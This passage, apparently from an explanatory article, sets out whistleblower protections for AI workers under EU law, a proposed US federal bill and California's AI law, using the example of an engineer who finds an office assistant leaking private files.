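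European Union law is broader in some respects. Since 2 August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report a breach inside their organisation or to a public authority, and in some cases those who go to the press, for example when nobody acted on an earlier report in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe they are reporting a breach of the law, and an engineer in San Francisco may have trouble using European rules against an American employer. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal AI whistleblower law in May 2025 that would cover dangers as well as violations.

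Many ordinary concerns fall outside California's AI law, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. The engineer who found that an office assistant could send private files to a stranger would be reporting a risk far below that threshold. She might have protection under California's general whistleblower law if she reasonably believed that the flaw broke privacy law, but otherwise she would depend on her manager.
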